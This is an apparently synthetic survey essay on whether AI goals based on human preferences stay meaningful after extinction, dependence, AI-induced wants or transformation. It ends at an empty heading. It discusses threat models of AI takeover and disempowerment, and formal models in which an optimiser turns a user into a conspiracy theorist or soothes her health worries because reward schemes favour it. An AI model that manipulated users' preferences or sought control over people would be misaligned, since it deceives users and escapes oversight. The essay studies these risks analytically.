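# Human Preferences and Human Agency After AI Has Reshaped the World

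## Preferences, agency and four possible outcomes

Many proposals for advanced artificial intelligence give the system the goal of doing what its user prefers, or what humanity would want on reflection. These proposals usually assume that people with preferences will still exist when the system acts, and that those preferences will be their own.

Suppose developers instruct an AI to do what humanity wants, but decades pass before it has the power to do so. If a pandemic has killed everyone by then, does the instruction still require the AI to do anything? Or suppose everyone is alive and well but, after decades of talking to the AI, wants only what it taught them to want. The AI can follow its instruction exactly, but it is hard to say whether it is then serving humanity or only acting on its own earlier output.

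A *value target* is what an AI's designers intend it to bring about or respect, usually people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y", where A may be one person or a group. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends a stricter definition for economics, in which the comparison must be total, meaning that it takes into account everything the person considers relevant. Under this definition, someone who craves cake does not prefer it if their worries about sugar outweigh the craving.

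*Preference satisfaction* means that the world is as a person wants it to be, whether or not she brought this about or knows of it. Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on standard theories, she need not feel fulfilled either. He retells a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. Parfit's preference is satisfied, though it seems odd to say that this has made his life better.

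*Agency* is a person's capacity to form and revise aims and to affect what happens by acting on them. Suppose a resident wants her town to keep its library. In one case, she campaigns and persuades the council to keep it. In another, an AI that runs the town's budget decides to keep it before she hears about the issue. Her preference is satisfied in both cases, but her actions affected the outcome only in the first.

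### Fred and the two boxes

What a person asks for can differ from what he wants. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but his helper knows the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision*, and uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred still wants box B.

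He offers four ways of stating what goes wrong if the helper simply hands over box A. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will later wish he had chosen differently. Fred wanted the box with the diamond, and A was only his guess. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have picked B.

In ordinary life these descriptions agree, so it hardly matters which one a helper relies on, but they differ in stranger cases. If Fred dies before he opens the box, he never feels disappointment or regret, but it remains true that he wanted the diamond and would have chosen B. If the helper instead talks Fred into loving empty boxes, he opens A with delight, and again only his original want and his informed choice count against the helper. A designer who defines volition by later regret and one who defines it by the original want might therefore build machines that behave alike today but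 very differently after an upheaval.

Yudkowsky also lists things the helper could do: advise Fred to ask for B, let him look inside both boxes, hand him B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, secretly move the diamond into A, or let Fred make his mistake and learn from it. Nearly all of these can end with Fred holding a diamond, but they differ greatly in how much of the choice they leave to him. Secretly moving the diamond gives Fred both the diamond he wants and the box he asked for, but leaves him with a false belief about how well he guesses.

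Adding one fact to Fred's knowledge is a small step. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want an AI to run. Fred would need years of education to answer. Different possible Freds would write different code, and the present Fred might not recognise any of those Freds. *Extrapolated volition* is what a person would want after specified improvements in knowledge, reasoning and character. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would first act on what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on.

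### Four outcomes

Four outcomes put targets of this sort under strain.

In *extinction*, no people survive but records of them do. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mentions the possibility that humans make a plan and AI systems carry it out after humans are gone. He says humanity would, in a sense, still be directing civilisation.

Under *dependence*, people are alive and cared for but have no influence. Yudkowsky points to *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect human life and prevent pain and distress but give no weight to liberty.

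With *induced wants*, people want what AI led them to want. In another of Parfit's cases, which Heathwood also discusses, someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you can satisfy at once from a free supply. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that you should accept, but Parfit thinks few people would. An AI that made people crave its company would raise the same problem.

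*Transformation* means that people or their world have changed so much that the old concepts no longer fit. Someone today who wants an AI to protect privacy means, roughly, that others should not read her letters or listen at her door. Suppose her descendants share memories directly and no longer distinguish their own thoughts from their neighbours'. An AI that enforced her wish would either have nothing to do or disrupt the way they live.

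The outcomes can overlap. People who cannot change their situation sometimes adjust their preferences to fit it, which philosophers call *adaptive preference*. A dependent population might therefore become content without anyone intending it.

### Four questions about a target

Asking whether a target is "still meaningful" after one of these outcomes conflates four questions. *Definition* is whether there is a fact about what the target requires. *Recovery* is whether anyone, including the AI, could find out that fact. *Authority* is whether the AI should follow the target, and *benefit* is whether anyone is better off if it does. The lists of outcomes and questions are used here to organize the discussion, and neither is a standard classification in the literature.

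Extinction shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that humanity, in its last year, fills in a long and careful questionnaire, and nearly everyone wants the forests restored and the great cathedrals kept in repair. Then a virus kills them all, and the machines keep running. The target is well defined, because it is the clear wishes of particular people on a particular date. Recovery only requires reading the files. Authority is less certain. People honour the wishes of the dead about their remains, but Heathwood doubts that they obviously do so for the sake of the dead. The natural answer about benefit is that there is none, because nobody will be left to walk in the forests.

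Not everyone accepts that last answer. On the simplest desire theory of well-being, any satisfied desire is a benefit, so the dead benefit when the trees grow back. The theory also implies that Parfit benefits from the stranger's cure, even though he never hears about it. Heathwood describes several ways to avoid these conclusions. Mark Overvold counts only desires for things that require the person's own existence, which rules out posthumous benefit but also any benefit to a devoted fan when her team wins. Another restriction counts a satisfied desire only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. This rules out a benefit both to Parfit and to the dead, but it also implies that a spouse's undiscovered affair does no harm.

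It is also unclear when the dead would benefit. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* treats whether a benefit requires awareness and when it occurs as separate questions that any desire theory must answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death lists the timing of posthumous harm among the open controversies. One answer, which Heathwood credits to Dale Dorsey, is that the benefit occurs at the time when the person held the desire. So the machines benefit the dead only if a benefit requires no awareness and there is a time at which it occurs. Anyone who wants the machines to carry on would do better to argue from authority, perhaps from a promise made to the dead, or from the worth of the forests themselves.

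Wants induced by an AI nearly reverse this pattern. They are easy to recover because people can be asked what they want, and people may well enjoy getting it. But their authority is in doubt, because it is unclear whether an AI should defer to wants it created. Yudkowsky holds that between humans, the matter is settled once a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. He does not extend this to a genie that explains the danger of a wish and then grants it because the wisher insists.

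Problems of definition and recovery look alike because the AI lacks an answer in both. The encyclopedia's account of incomplete preferences helps to tell them apart. A person may not yet have ranked two options but would reach one particular ranking on reflection, in which case the problem is recovery. Reflection could also lead her to any of several rankings, or she may have no common basis for comparing the options, as when someone tries to rank the loss of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. Better records do not help in the last two cases, because there is no settled ranking to find.

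### Are preferences the right starting point?

AI research usually targets human preferences, an approach it took from economics. Around the start of the twentieth century, economists stopped trying to measure pleasure and treated preference orderings as basic. Later theorems showed that a numerical utility function can represent any ordering that obeys certain axioms. Machines are well suited to maximising a number, and AI researchers used the idea in methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's comparisons of its outputs.

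*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are not basic. A preference, on this account, ranks one option above another but leaves out why. People construct their rankings from reasons and from richer concepts such as honesty, beauty or health. In the paper's model, a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs those standards against one another where she can, and then decides. In one example, she must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have no ranking until she has weighed the standards, and perhaps not even then. An AI that has learned only her past rankings has little to go on when the options are new, as they would be after AI has transformed the world.

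There is also a difficulty about recovery. AI researchers commonly assume that the probability of a choice *c* follows

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Now reverse the signs of both β and U. Their product is unchanged, so the formula predicts exactly the same behaviour for a person who pursues what she wants and for one who reliably pursues what she hates. No quantity of recorded choices separates the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a taste for simpler explanations does not remove this kind of ambiguity either. Their own suggestion is to assume that people make sensible use of limited time and thought. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about people and does not come out of the data.

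Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. They object to using preferences as the target for a general assistant that someone uses for years. When drift or an addictive environment changes what a person wants, the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones, and preferences alone do not settle which set the assistant should serve. They would align such a system with standards for being a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, since raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

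This seems right about what preferences leave out, but the four outcomes still apply. Standards for a good assistant also come from particular people at a particular time, and an AI could outlive those people or persuade them to change their standards.

### Powerful AI and human disempowerment

Dependence involves *disempowerment*, the loss of people's influence over their own lives or over the course of society. Bales shows that disempowerment does not necessarily follow from AI becoming powerful, because that inference confuses two meanings of "power". *Power-over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. When one party holds it illegitimately, which Bales calls domination, the other party is disempowered by definition. *Power-to* is the ability to get things done, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer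 grows rich, and her patients can do more as well. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, concerns power-to.

Getting from there to disempowerment requires further premises. The AI's goals must be broad enough that controlling civilisation would help achieve them. Control might help a system that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever, but it would be of little use to one that gives advice on a single stock trade within the next minute. The AI must also fall in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to control people but weak enough that their labour or resistance still matters to it. Finally, force must work better than trade, and among nations it often does not. An AI with unlimited goals could disempower people even if the last two conditions were not met, by taking the land and resources they live on without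 controlling anyone.

Dung is more confident in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He argues that disempowering humanity is useful for a wide range of misaligned goals, so a capable AI with such goals will try to do it, and that if it tries by 2100, it will succeed by 2100. The disagreement is largely about how ambitious those goals would be. Bales grants that the case is relatively strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and pursue power without limit, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and leaves the question open.

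Disempowerment also has distinct parts. Bales separates domination from *incapacitation*, the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, and from *disenfranchisement*, humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. He imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources and running a good society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People in that world could get much of what they want for their own lives, but their wishes for the galaxy would have no effect.

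Bales focuses on AI systems that actively seize power. He sets aside a slower route, now often called gradual disempowerment, in which widespread use of AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and steer. In a footnote, he adds that AI systems might exercise power by shaping what people believe and prefer. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. People could keep all their votes and offices but use them to pursue aims an AI had given them.

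## How AI can reduce human influence and change what people want

People could lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process in which companies, governments and individuals hand tasks to AI because it does them better or more cheaply. No single decision does much harm, but together they leave people with little say over the economy, the state or their own culture.

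Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a song or a religion needs an audience that will pass it on. An institution that harms people badly enough therefore undermines itself. Institutions' dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

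### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms supply coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because some other firm needs their work. If AI does that work, people lose their main source of income, and firms have less reason to produce what those people want.

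Earlier machines also replaced workers, but each took over a narrow task and people moved to other work. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may take over that judgement as well. Firms that insist on human oversight would then lose business to firms that do not. Workers and employers would also stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, which would make the switch to AI more likely. In their simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore not disprove the prediction, so it is hard to test early on.

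In *relative disempowerment*, the milder result, people grow richer through shares or government payments, but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. This resembles what this report calls dependence. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Governments depend on people too. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. They compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. The comparison has limits, since Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, though it built its democratic institutions long before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily.

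Soldiers and police also matter because they can refuse orders. A government that plans to fire on a crowd has to worry that its troops, who come from the same population, won't obey. Automated forces would remove that worry, and AI surveillance could let the government prevent protests from forming. Elections might continue. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

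### Why one institution may not rescue another

Suppose a government responds to mass unemployment by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This deals with the poverty, but citizens now depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the economy does people less harm only as long as the state continues to support them.

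Other remedies have similar drawbacks, because the links between the economy, the state and culture can spread harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. A government that regulates AI-made media to protect its citizens gains power over what they hear. Giving voters more direct control over the state makes it more responsive, but also more exposed to whatever has shaped their opinions. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

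### Culture and the reflexivity problem

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution, in which beliefs, customs and stories compete to spread among people. Many harmful ideas have spread this way, but the damage was limited because an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI weakens this limit because it can write, recommend and consume cultural material itself, so an idea could keep spreading even as it harmed people.

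A small early example is Sydney, a volatile and manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered the story, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm has been small, but the character spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

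More ordinary pressures could have the same effect. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people cannot easily get from others. AI-made stories and songs are cheap, and companies can tailor them to one listener. Human culture could still survive. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future to that of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose communities have little influence over the states they live in.

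In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that culture is the most dangerous of the three areas. He defines *memetic capture* as a process in which AI systems take over how communities produce, select, pass on and contest their culture, until that culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing or responds to human preferences, and people can no longer recognise the change. AI can displace people as the makers of culture, as the editors who decide what spreads, and as the partners with whom others work out what they believe. Sahoo considers this last displacement the most profound.

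The last part of his definition leads to what he calls the *reflexivity problem*. Someone who loses her job knows it, but someone who has gradually come to prefer AI company to human company may find nothing missing from her life, because she judges it by her new preferences. Elections, boycotts and public consultations rely on people noticing that something is wrong, so Sahoo thinks they cannot be enough. He proposes that citizens' assemblies with binding powers set rules that apply before companies release AI products.

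One difficulty is that culture shapes the assemblies' members too. Another is that even if they ruled on each class of product in advance, as Sahoo wants, they would meet in 18-month cycles, and later members would have grown up with whatever earlier members approved.

Culture has always shaped people's preferences. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. So the fact that AI has shaped what people want is not enough reason to object to the new culture. That culture may also satisfy people's preferences very well, if those preferences have changed along with it. Critics therefore need some other standard, such as what people wanted before, what is good for them, or how the change came about.

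### Would owners, voters or AI advisers keep control?

One objection is that AI companies will have human owners, who will keep their power even if workers lose theirs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well on income from capital, but cite an essay by Millidge, who argues that ownership does not preserve power during rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost ground to entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs were people too, however, so this example only shows power moving from one group of people to another. But even if the owners of AI companies do keep control, almost everyone else will have lost it.

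Voters could also keep control, since a government that no longer needs their taxes still needs their votes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may be unable to understand or criticise what an AI-run state does, and that the state would lose little by ignoring them. But as long as elections are fair and officials obey the result, politicians who ignore voters lose their jobs. The reply is therefore strongest if officials find ways around elections or if AI shapes what voters want. In the second case, the argument depends on AI's influence on culture.

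Perhaps each person could have a loyal AI adviser that keeps up with events on her behalf. Kulveit and colleagues recommend research on such advisers but deny that aligning individual systems is sufficient, because each one can do exactly what its user asks while society as a whole drifts. For example, a company's AI might cut costs by dismissing the staff. The staff's own advisers could explain what was happening and negotiate well, but their help would be worth less if the staff had nothing left to bargain with.

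Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that this account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh include feedback that strengthens the risks but none that restrains them. In both, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies. What people do will also depend on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off major conflict before the technology arrives, a break that Jedlička calls a *social singularity*.

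*Gradual Disempowerment* came out before this criticism but answers part of it. It considers whether people would notice the change and coordinate to stop it, and argues that they might not, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion, and countries that held back would fall behind others. It also discusses taxes on AI revenue and limits on AI autonomy, but treats them mostly as stopgaps. It does not estimate how strong opposition would be compared with the pressures against it, so it is hard to know whether the process would run to completion. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that, even for military AI alone, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

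### Can AI change people's minds?

The cultural part of the argument assumes that AI can influence what people think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

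To help the human side, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. The AI shifted opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 8.2 points more than ordinary participants did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

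In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and typing speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The advantage seems to come largely from how much information the AI can supply.

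Another experiment tested whether an AI could change people's actions as well as their opinions. The AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

These are large effects for short conversations, but they don't establish that AI can change what people want. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, so the results don't show that chatbots push people towards particular views in normal use. An opinion on a policy is also less basic than a value, and someone who changes her mind after hearing relevant facts may still want the same things. All the conversations were in text, and the researchers mainly measured what people thought immediately afterwards. The findings apply most directly to political campaigns, where Hackenburg and colleagues worry that whoever has the best AI could win.

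### Evidence from ordinary chatbot use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how AI affects people when nobody has told it to persuade them, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values.

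The paper's example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, even though she does not really hold that view. Or it might draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

Situational disempowerment is narrower than losing influence over society. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values counts as situationally empowered, though he controls very little. The concept is closer to induced wants than to dependence, and it assumes that people have authentic values to depart from.

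Transcripts rarely reveal a person's authentic values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as a chatbot confirming a delusion or a user letting it make her moral judgements. AI models classified the transcripts, and in a validation test, over 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot could seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software development.

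The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something do not always tell the chatbot.

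Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models, but the kind of users who leave ratings may also have changed, and the researchers do not settle on a cause.

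Users gave these interactions a thumbs-up more often than average, even when the transcript suggested that they had come to believe something false. Ratings fell below average when users had acted against their values, but this is partly because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs for identifying these cases.

Training AI on high ratings could make disempowering replies more common. Sharma and colleagues tested this using a *preference model*, which scores possible answers during training, and 360 artificial prompts designed to draw disempowering replies from a chatbot. When they chose the answers the model scored highest, such replies became neither much more nor much less common.

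The study covers one company's product. It examines each conversation separately, so it cannot track a person over months. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### People who feel AI gives them more agency

Many regular users report that AI empowers them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and observation at home and at work. Four of the nine authors worked for Google or its unit Jigsaw.

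Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency. They said that AI helped them finish tasks, think clearly, manage their emotions and deal with other people. Fewer said that it helped them with large institutions, but a parent in Singapore used a chatbot to learn about support for a son with autism, and could then judge whether the clinicians were competent. An American business owner kept using her chatbot even after it said it would produce an investor presentation and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it. She thought that its help overall, which included helping her leave a religious cult, far outweighed this failure.

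Beacock and colleagues caution that feeling more capable is different from being more capable, and a small study of daily users leaves out people who tried chatbots and gave up. People whose lives were unstable reported the largest gains. In the Claude data, rates of disempowerment potential were higher where there were signs of vulnerability. We can't tell from either study whether people in difficulty both benefit most from AI and are most at risk from it, or whether some of them feel helped when they are not.

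The interviews also bear on the reflexivity problem, because many participants worried about what AI was doing to them. One man stopped himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum because he was afraid of "getting dumb". A German actor felt powerless over how AI would change society. So, at least in 2025, these users could still see a possible harm, but they did not plan to change how they used AI because the benefits seemed greater. This fits the account of Kulveit and colleagues, in which people can see the risk and still have good reasons to carry on.

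### From single conversations to whole societies

AI can give someone more control over her own life while people in general lose influence over society, so neither the Claude data nor the interviews test the larger claim directly. Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two might be connected. Before AI competes with people on its own, people who work with AI will compete with people who work without it. If those who work with AI do better but their work reflects their values less faithfully, a growing share of the economy and culture will come from people who are not quite expressing their own views. This is a hypothesis, not something their study observed.

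Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) simulates governments that focus on visible crises and delegate more and more decisions to AI. In the simulation, people irreversibly lose the capacity to challenge those decisions within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if there are safeguards such as formal procedures for contesting them. These figures depend on the equations Sahoo chose to describe institutions and are not measurements of any real government.

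Kulveit and colleagues list things researchers could measure in real societies, including AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how complex laws have become. Culture is harder to measure. Researchers can count how many popular songs or articles people wrote, but a falling count would not show whether people were worse off. Asking people would not settle that question either if the same culture had shaped their answers.

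## Which moment's preferences count

People's preferences change over time, so an AI that serves them has to choose which moment's preferences to serve. Suppose Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and help her order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this case to ask whether the assistant should obey the earlier Alice or the present one. Refusing would override the only Alice it can still help, but agreeing would make her original instruction pointless.

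The assistant can also change what Alice will want later. If developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly without guilt and is sincerely satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified. These are induced wants, even though nobody told the assistant to persuade her of anything.

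### A model of changing preferences

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a *Markov decision process*. The world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores that step. The AI looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the *horizon*. The reward function never changes, so this model suits a video game with fixed scoring rules better than it suits Alice, whose preferences can change.

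The *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues adds the person's *cognitive state*, written θ. This covers anything in her mind that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change both the world and the cognitive state. In symbols, a DR-MDP is

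⟨S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ}⟩

where S is the set of world states, Θ the set of cognitive states and A the set of actions. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken when the world is in s and the person is in θ, leads to s′ and θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that someone in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

R_θ can also score steps that happen while the person is in some other state. A sober woman has views about whether her friends should let her drive when she is drunk, and she may have quite different views once she is drunk. Every step therefore has several scores, one for each θ. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by all of them, that is, if no policy π maximises

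E_π[Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]

for every reachable θ at once. The mathematics then leaves open what the AI should do until someone chooses which scores to count.

In this model, θ includes beliefs, so someone who stops wanting a medicine after learning that it is dangerous may have a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues think it would generally be better to separate changes in beliefs from changes in values, but they doubt that preference-learning methods can fully do this.

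### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores each showing at −100, even one that would happen after he had become a believer. Influenced Bob scores each showing at +100. The scores used here for doing nothing, 10 from natural Bob and −100 from influenced Bob, come from a second example, about a personal trainer, which the researchers describe as mathematically identical.

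Suppose each step gets the score Bob gives it at the time. He begins in his natural state, so the first conspiracy theory he sees scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Over H steps, always showing him conspiracy theories gives a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), and never showing them gives 10H.

| Steps | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 5 | 300 | 50 |
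| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The exact score for doing nothing matters little. If natural Bob gave doing nothing a score of 0, the two policies would tie at two steps, and turning him into a conspiracy theorist would still be better from three.

### Scoring each step as it happens

Adding up the scores in this way gives the *real-time reward*, Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), where θ_t is the person's cognitive state at step t. It is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to optimising it, because each click reflects the user's cognitive state when she clicks.

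Their Theorem 1 shows that Bob's case does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. It concerns finite settings with no randomness and two cognitive states, where one action permanently moves the person from the first state to the second. The theorem compares the best long-run average score per step that the AI can earn if it never changes her with an average it could earn after changing her, using her new scores. If the second average is higher by some fixed margin, every optimal policy under real-time reward will change her, provided the horizon is long enough. Changing her may lower the AI's score at first, but the gain grows with the number of steps and eventually exceeds any such loss. The theorem does not cover Bob himself, because he can return to his natural state, but the same arithmetic applies.

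Defending the result on the grounds that Bob's high scores show he is better off as a believer assumes that the two Bobs score on the same scale. It also gives each of them a reason to exaggerate. Natural Bob could score his objection at −10,000 to outweigh all the later enjoyment, but influenced Bob could then raise his scores too, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Real-time reward is harder to defend in another example. In her ordinary state, a person gives the AI 5 points when it leaves her alone and 0 when it influences her. Once influenced, she scores more generously, giving 25 points when it leaves her alone and 20 when it influences her. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favours influencing her, even though in both states she prefers to be left alone.

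### Letting the last or the first self decide

The *final reward* objective, Σ_t R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), scores every step by the preferences the person has at the end. One reason to use it is that people often understand an experience better afterwards. Under this objective, the AI should influence Bob even if it has only one step, because the believer he becomes will give that step +100, and natural Bob's −100 is not counted.

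Carroll and colleagues think that RLHF, as developers usually apply it to chatbots, resembles final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it. A rater can prefer an answer because it is better, but also because it flatters her or hides information from her.

*Initial reward* scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start, Σ_t R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). It protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, since every showing lowers the score by 100. But if he is already a believer when the AI learns his preferences, then under this objective the AI should keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, and turn him back into a believer if he happens to stop believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because a believer will repeat that he wants more.

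Lock-in can also mean preventing someone from discovering a new taste. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* in which players come to enjoy whatever task they do. A player starts out caring only about carrying plates, and a robot partner serves his initial preferences. He is about to drop an onion in a pot, which would raise the team's score. To serve those initial preferences, the robot should block him, because he might start to enjoy handling onions and carry fewer plates.

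An AI serving someone's initial preferences can still have reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Maximizing initial reward requires the assistant to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will then hate it and score every step at −10.

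In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit himself was interested in whether past desires give us reasons now. Some desires depend on their own persistence. If you want to swim this evening, you probably want to do so only if you still feel like it by then. A young man's ambition to be a poet may have no such condition, yet if he no longer cares about poetry at sixty, it seems odd for him to write poems for the sake of his younger self. Parfit used such cases against people who hold that we should give equal weight to all the times in our lives. If these people think future desires give us reasons now, they need to explain why past desires do not.

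In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a choice about one's own life rather like a group decision, using a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves. No one self makes the whole decision, but the result depends heavily on the weights. With fixed weights and the scores used above, the AI should leave Bob alone only if natural Bob has at least about 65% of the weight. It is also unclear how much weight influenced Bob should have, since he will exist only if the AI creates him.

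### Limiting the AI's influence

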